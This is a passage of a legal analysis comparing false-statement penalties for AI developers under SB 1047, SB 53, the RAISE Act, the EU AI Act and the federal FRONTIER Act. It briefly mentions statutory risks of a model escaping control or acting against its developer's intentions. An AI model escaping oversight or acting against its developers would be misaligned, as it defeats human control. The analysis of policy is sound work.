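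The officer would also need to have been personally involved in the report. Cruise's chief legal officer had not reviewed either of the first two reports to NHTSA, and a paralegal had filed the second on his own. SB 1047's July text would have closed this gap by requiring a senior executive to sign the annual certification and list what he or she had reviewed. Without such a rule, an AI company could leave its filings to junior staff who knew little about the tests, and a prosecutor would probably have to settle for a fine against the company.

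## Civil penalties for false statements in later laws and bills

After SB 1047 failed, legislators mostly stopped threatening the person who signs a safety report with penalties and chose to fine the company instead. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the leading federal bill of 2026 all take this approach. They differ in how careless a company must be, and where it must make the false claim, to be fined.

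### How SB 53 changed before it passed

Wiener's second bill originally set a fine of up to $10 million and had no exception for honest mistakes. Legislators cut the maximum to $1 million and exempted developers' good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists both changes among those made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the law's heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

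The exception probably mattered more than the tenfold cut. The ban does not require the company to know that its statement is false, so without the exception, a company that relied on a flawed but respectable bioweapons test could have owed a fine for reporting the result. The exception lets the company defend itself by showing that the test was reasonable and that it believed the result. A California court would probably expect the company to prove this, since the company is relying on the exception and holds the records. In a perjury trial, by contrast, the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer did not believe the statement.

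Part of Andrew Ng's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to the exception, because an honest developer can still lose if a court thinks its confidence was unreasonable. But the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine for the company, with no jail time for anyone.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those above the revenue threshold, also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. This second rule matters a lot because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and does not set standards for what it must contain. A company that commits to little still may not claim to have kept a commitment it broke.

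Both parts apply no matter where the company makes the statement. If a chief executive says on a podcast that the company's model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, after its testers have found that it can, the company faces the same liability as it would for a false report. No perjury clause could apply to the podcast, because the executive signed nothing.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also narrows the ban. In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the term covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A company that lied about how often its model helps people commit ordinary fraud would not usually violate SB 53, though consumer protection law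 might apply.

SB 53 prohibits smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section applies only to large developers. The Attorney General might still sue a smaller developer under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices and carries much lower penalties.

A ban on misleading public statements also raises a constitutional problem that perjury laws do not. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military honors. The justices in the majority did not treat falsity alone as enough to remove First Amendment protection, but they distinguished perjury and lies to federal officials, which the government may punish. Product claims in advertisements get less protection than political speech, so SB 53's ban is probably constitutional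 when applied to them. A developer would have a better argument if the state fined it for what its chief executive said about AI risk in a newspaper debate over regulation.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with larger penalties than SB 53's. It prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the safety documents it required, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if legislators amended it to resemble California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, has maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. California's fine for a first false statement also fell from $10 million to $1 million during negotiations.

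The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as state frontier-safety statutes that the federal bill was aimed at. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly concern the outside organizations that check AI systems, so they bear more on whether an auditor is honest and independent than on what a developer tells the public.

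The European Union's AI Act sets much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. National authorities can impose smaller fines for misleading answers about other AI systems.

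| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU AI Act, other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Frontier developers, but only large ones can be fined | Mainly large frontier developers | Providers of the models | Companies answering an authority or an official assessment body |
| Which statements | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk, and about large developers' compliance with their frameworks | Broadly as in SB 53 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request |
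| State of mind | None specified | Broadly as in SB 53 | Intent or negligence | None required, but it affects the size of the fine |
| Exception | Good faith and reasonable | Broadly as in SB 53 | No separate one | No separate one, but a lower maximum for small companies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher |
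| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | European Commission | National authorities |

The European rules on false answers apply only to answers to an official's question. A developer that misleads the public in a blog post does not break those rules, although it may break another of the act's duties. SB 53 covers the blog post, but the developer might earn back the maximum fine in an hour.

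### SB 53 in its first year

No court appears to have fined a company under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In the lawsuit he filed in November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's answers to his office were incomplete.

The best-known accusation under the law came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not think this one could do. It conceded that the framework's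 wording was ambiguous.

The accusation was mainly that OpenAI had not followed its framework, which SB 53 penalizes separately from false statements. But the same facts could support a false-statement claim if OpenAI had also told the public that it was complying. The good-faith exception would then be central. OpenAI would argue that it sincerely believed its reading of the sentence, and the Attorney General would have to answer that no reasonable reader could have read it that way, or that a company should not benefit from the vagueness of a rule it wrote. A perjury case on these facts would fail, because an officer who sincerely believes one reading of an ambiguous sentence is not lying.

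False statements about private test results will usually come to light only if an employee reports them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. A contractor who ran a failed bioweapons test would know as much as an employee but have less protection under this law.

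The law will also produce little public evidence about lying. From January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year on disclosures by protected employees, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

### The FRONTIER Act's rule on transparency reports

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the bill was drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

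The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each group must meet the duties of the groups below it.

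Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the languages it supports, and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, with their results. Section 4(e) of the bill prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in the report, or conveying "a false impression", about any required subject. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

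This resembles SB 53, but the word "knowingly" narrows liability considerably. If a company's officer honestly reported a favorable bioweapons test result without opening the test report that contradicted it, the company could owe a fine under SB 53 but would owe nothing under section 4(e), since nobody knowingly made an inaccurate statement.

The good-faith exception has little effect in the federal bill, because a company that knows a statement is inaccurate can seldom claim to have made it in good faith. It might protect a harmless rounded figure that the company knows is inexact. It would also matter if a court applied "knowingly" only to inaccurate statements and not to false impressions. The grammar allows that reading, though I doubt the drafters meant it.

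"Knowingly" also brings back the problem of divided knowledge. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the company's car had dragged a woman, but the man who wrote the report to NHTSA said he did not. An AI company that published a false transparency report in similar circumstances could argue that the people who wrote it did not know it was false. SB 53 leaves less room for that argument, because it would be difficult to convince a judge that a company acted reasonably in publishing an account that 100 of its employees could have corrected.

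Section 4(e) is broader than SB 53 in two respects. It does not require an inaccuracy to be material, so a developer that knowingly listed a language its model does not support would violate the bill. It would also cover small frontier developers, which SB 53's penalty section does not.

The greatest weakness of section 4(e) is that it covers only the transparency report. The bill would also require large developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of an outside auditor's findings, but section 4(e) applies to neither. A company could describe a critical audit as broadly positive in its summary without being fined under the section. It would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report with the summary, so a careful reader could catch the exaggeration. The section also doesn't cover statements a chief executive makes on a podcast.

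The rule applies to some reports that the public cannot see. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons may delay publication if it sends the report to the Commerce Department. Section 4(e) still applies because the document is a transparency report, and § 1001 also applies because the document goes to a federal agency.

Omitting information can be riskier under the bill than misstating it. Suppose again that an officer reports the test that the model passed in May and omits the one it failed in March. The omission could convey a false impression, but the report must also include the result of each assessment of catastrophic risk that the company conducted under its framework. If the March test was one of those, the company has failed to publish required information, and the general penalty for violating section 4 does not depend on what anyone knew. The company's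 best defense would be that the March test was informal and not part of the framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their early tests informal.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The federal fine could therefore be far larger than California's, which is also capped at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a lie was worth $10 million to the company and had a one in ten chance of discovery. If the fine grew by $1 million a day, the expected penalty would match the gain after 100 days. Under SB 53, the expected fine would remain at most $100,000.

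Whether the fine would grow over time is debatable. A company "makes" a statement once, on the day it publishes the report, but a report left on a website arguably conveys a false impression every day. A government lawyer would therefore have good reason to plead a false impression even when the statement was simply false.

### The bill's other documents

For other documents, the bill has separate rules or none at all. The table sets out what happens if each contains a falsehood.

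| Document | Who would be responsible | State of mind | Good-faith exception | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Any frontier developer | Knowing | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation, per day |
| Incident report to the Commerce Department | Any frontier developer | No rule in the bill; § 1001 requires a knowing and willful lie | None needed | Up to five years in prison under § 1001 |
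| Registration statement | Large developer | None specified | No | $10,000 per day |
| Annual compliance audit | Outside auditor | No rule in the bill | None | § 1001, if the auditor lied in a federal matter |
| Verifier's assessment report | Licensed verifier | Knowing, and the falsehood must be material | No | Loss of license, and § 1001 |
| Post-assessment report | Very large developer | None specified, but the falsehood must be material | No | Up to $1 million per violation, per day |

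Developers would have to send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. The bill has no rule on false statements in these reports, so the government would rely on § 1001. A lie could therefore lead to prison, but a careless false statement would probably go unpunished. The Attorney General might argue that an inaccurate report does not satisfy the duty to report, but the bill requires little detail, and a company would usually have supplied something under each heading.

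There are good reasons for leniency here, because a company is likely to get facts wrong three days into an emergency, and a fine for every error would encourage it to write as little as possible. The bill also lets developers amend their reports. But if a prosecutor thinks a company lied and cannot prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, the bill provides no lesser false-statement penalty to seek instead. Cruise's crash report was a similar document, and NHTSA was able to settle for a civil penalty about six weeks before prosecutors announced the criminal case.

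The same gap applies to the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would have to send the department, normally every three months. These summaries describe models that the public may never see, so outsiders would have the least chance of noticing a false statement in them.

The registration statement has the strictest rule, though its contents are the least important. It lists a large developer's names and addresses, its major owners, and three people whom officials can contact. A developer that "submits false information" in it owes $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, with no exception for honest or trivial errors. Read literally, the text treats a mistyped address more harshly than an honest but careless misreport of a weapons test. A strict rule is easier to defend for facts that a company can look up, although a court or regulator would presumably not pursue a typing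 error.

The bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving its assessment, a developer would have to send the department its own report summarizing the key findings, any significant concerns, and the verifier's opinion of the developer's planned corrections. The developer would owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in this report. The bill does not require proof that anyone knew the report was wrong, and it has no good-faith exception, so a company that honestly misunderstood a serious criticism and summarized it wrongly could be liable.

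This is the bill's toughest false-statement rule on safety, and it is easy to apply. The verifier sends its assessment directly to the department and the developer at the same time, so officials can compare it with the developer's report. If the verifier later finds that the report has become inaccurate or misleading, it has seven days to tell the department. The penalty does not cover the developer's response to such a warning, or what the developer tells the verifier in between. Those statements are left to § 1001. A lie to this verifier would be much easier to bring within that statute than a lie to one of the White House accord's private auditors, because the verifier's reports must go to a federal agency.

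### Who signs

The FRONTIER Act would require certifications from outsiders but would not require an AI company executive to sign any of these documents. The lead auditor would certify the results of the annual audit, and the verifier's lead partner would certify that the assessment report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". SB 1047's July text would have required the developer's chief technology officer to make the certification.

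The verifier does not certify under penalty of perjury. The certification is also unqualified, so a cautious partner would want to add that it reflects the verifier's belief or note any limits on the company's cooperation. The report has a place to list limits on the verifier's access. An honest mistake would not violate the bill, which prohibits verifiers only from knowingly making material misrepresentations or omissions.

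The consequences for a verifier that lied are unclear. The department must revoke the license of a verifier that fails in its obligations, which would end its business in this field, but the section's civil penalties apply to developers. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection does not prevent criminal prosecution, so § 1001 would be the main threat to the partner who signed. The outside auditor, who does not need a license, faces even weaker penalties.

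SB 1047's final text had the opposite imbalance. It included a fine for auditors who lied but no comparable fine for a chief technology officer who made a false statement of compliance.

The developer's own staff sign nothing, so a company could leave its transparency reports to a junior employee, as Cruise did with its crash reports. The outside audit might reduce this problem, because the auditor has to assess whether senior staff are in charge of the framework, but none of those staff has to vouch for a particular result.

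### Ten years for disobeying an order

The bill's only criminal penalty is for violating orders under Section 8, not for false reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary renews it on fresh findings. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs or induces someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, per day.

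A lie can still be part of that crime. The Secretary can write an order that lets a model run only while certain safeguards are in place. If an executive tells the department that the safeguards are working while knowing they are switched off, and keeps the model running, the company has both broken the order and made a false statement. Without an order, the same lie would ordinarily carry the five-year maximum under § 1001.

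The drafters thus reserved their own prison term for cases where a company defies a specific order about a specific danger. This avoids the objection critics made to SB 1047, because an executive who has received an order knows what it requires and does not have to predict anything.

### State law and the bill's prospects

The July text would have cut back the state laws. Section 9 prohibits states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. A developer would argue that this displaces SB 53's ban on false statements. If that argument succeeded, California would lose its rules on careless claims and on statements in podcasts and blog posts, and the federal rule replacing them would cover only knowing falsehoods in one kind of report.

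Section 9 preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include perjury, the felony of filing a false instrument and ordinary consumer fraud. SB 53's protection of employees who report wrongdoing is probably also safe, because whistleblowing is not one of the three preempted subjects. That is fortunate, since the stand-alone bill has no whistleblower protection. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act did include one, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

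State attorneys general who opted in to receive developers' reports could also sue for the bill's civil penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put a state's case on hold. California's Attorney General could then seek a daily fine for a knowing lie, for which SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill that would switch to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text was still unreleased ten days later, so section 4(e) may also change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That would be difficult to decide for false-statement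 rules, because SB 53's rule covers more statements and more careless ones, but the federal fine can be many times larger and applies to smaller companies.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. At a panel on 1 December, lawmakers and lobbyists were still debating whether Congress should override state AI regulation at all (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

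The next Congress will be more receptive to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

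Other federal proposals differ more from SB 1047. The reported prison terms in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are for prohibited development, and Anthropic's draft would supplement developers' own reports with registered evaluators. Neither would need a perjury clause to make lying to a federal agency a crime, since § 1001 would apply to any filing it required. A false-statement clause in a federal bill matters mainly for what companies tell the public and for falsehoods that aren't willful.

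### Why legislators preferred fines

The move to civil penalties was partly political. The argument that SB 1047 could send developers to jail had badly damaged the bill, and its sponsors had given up the perjury clause before the veto. SB 53 followed with no criminal penalty for false reports and drew support from Anthropic. But removing the threat of prison and reducing the fine did not satisfy the strongest opponents. After legislators had cut the maximum fine to $1 million, the committee's analysis still listed Chamber of Progress, which had attacked SB 1047's perjury clause, as an opponent of SB 53, and three other trade groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

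Civil penalties also suit the reports that these laws require. SB 1047 would have required a named officer to send a certification to a state office, whereas SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act rely heavily on documents that companies publish on their own websites. These documents are often written by a team and unsigned. Legislators could have required an officer to sign each one under penalty of perjury, but then every system card would have carried the risk of a criminal investigation, and lawyers would have removed the most informative details.

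A fine can also apply to conduct that perjury law does not cover. Suppose a company announces that "independent experts found no serious risk" in its new model, but the experts said this about the chemical weapons tests and were never shown the biological ones. A perjury prosecutor would have no case, because the statement is literally true, nobody swore to it, and the public relations manager who wrote it did not know about the biological tests. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was materially misleading and that a company that knew about both sets of tests could not reasonably have published it. The Attorney General would have to convince a court only that this was more likely than not.

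If an executive had written the same sentence knowing what it concealed, the company's maximum fine would still be $1 million, and SB 53 would not require the executive to pay any of it. The state could add a personal fine for knowing deception without bringing back perjury penalties. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes such a fine for developers' false reports, so an executive who is willing to lie only in public, and never to an official, can leave the shareholders to pay.
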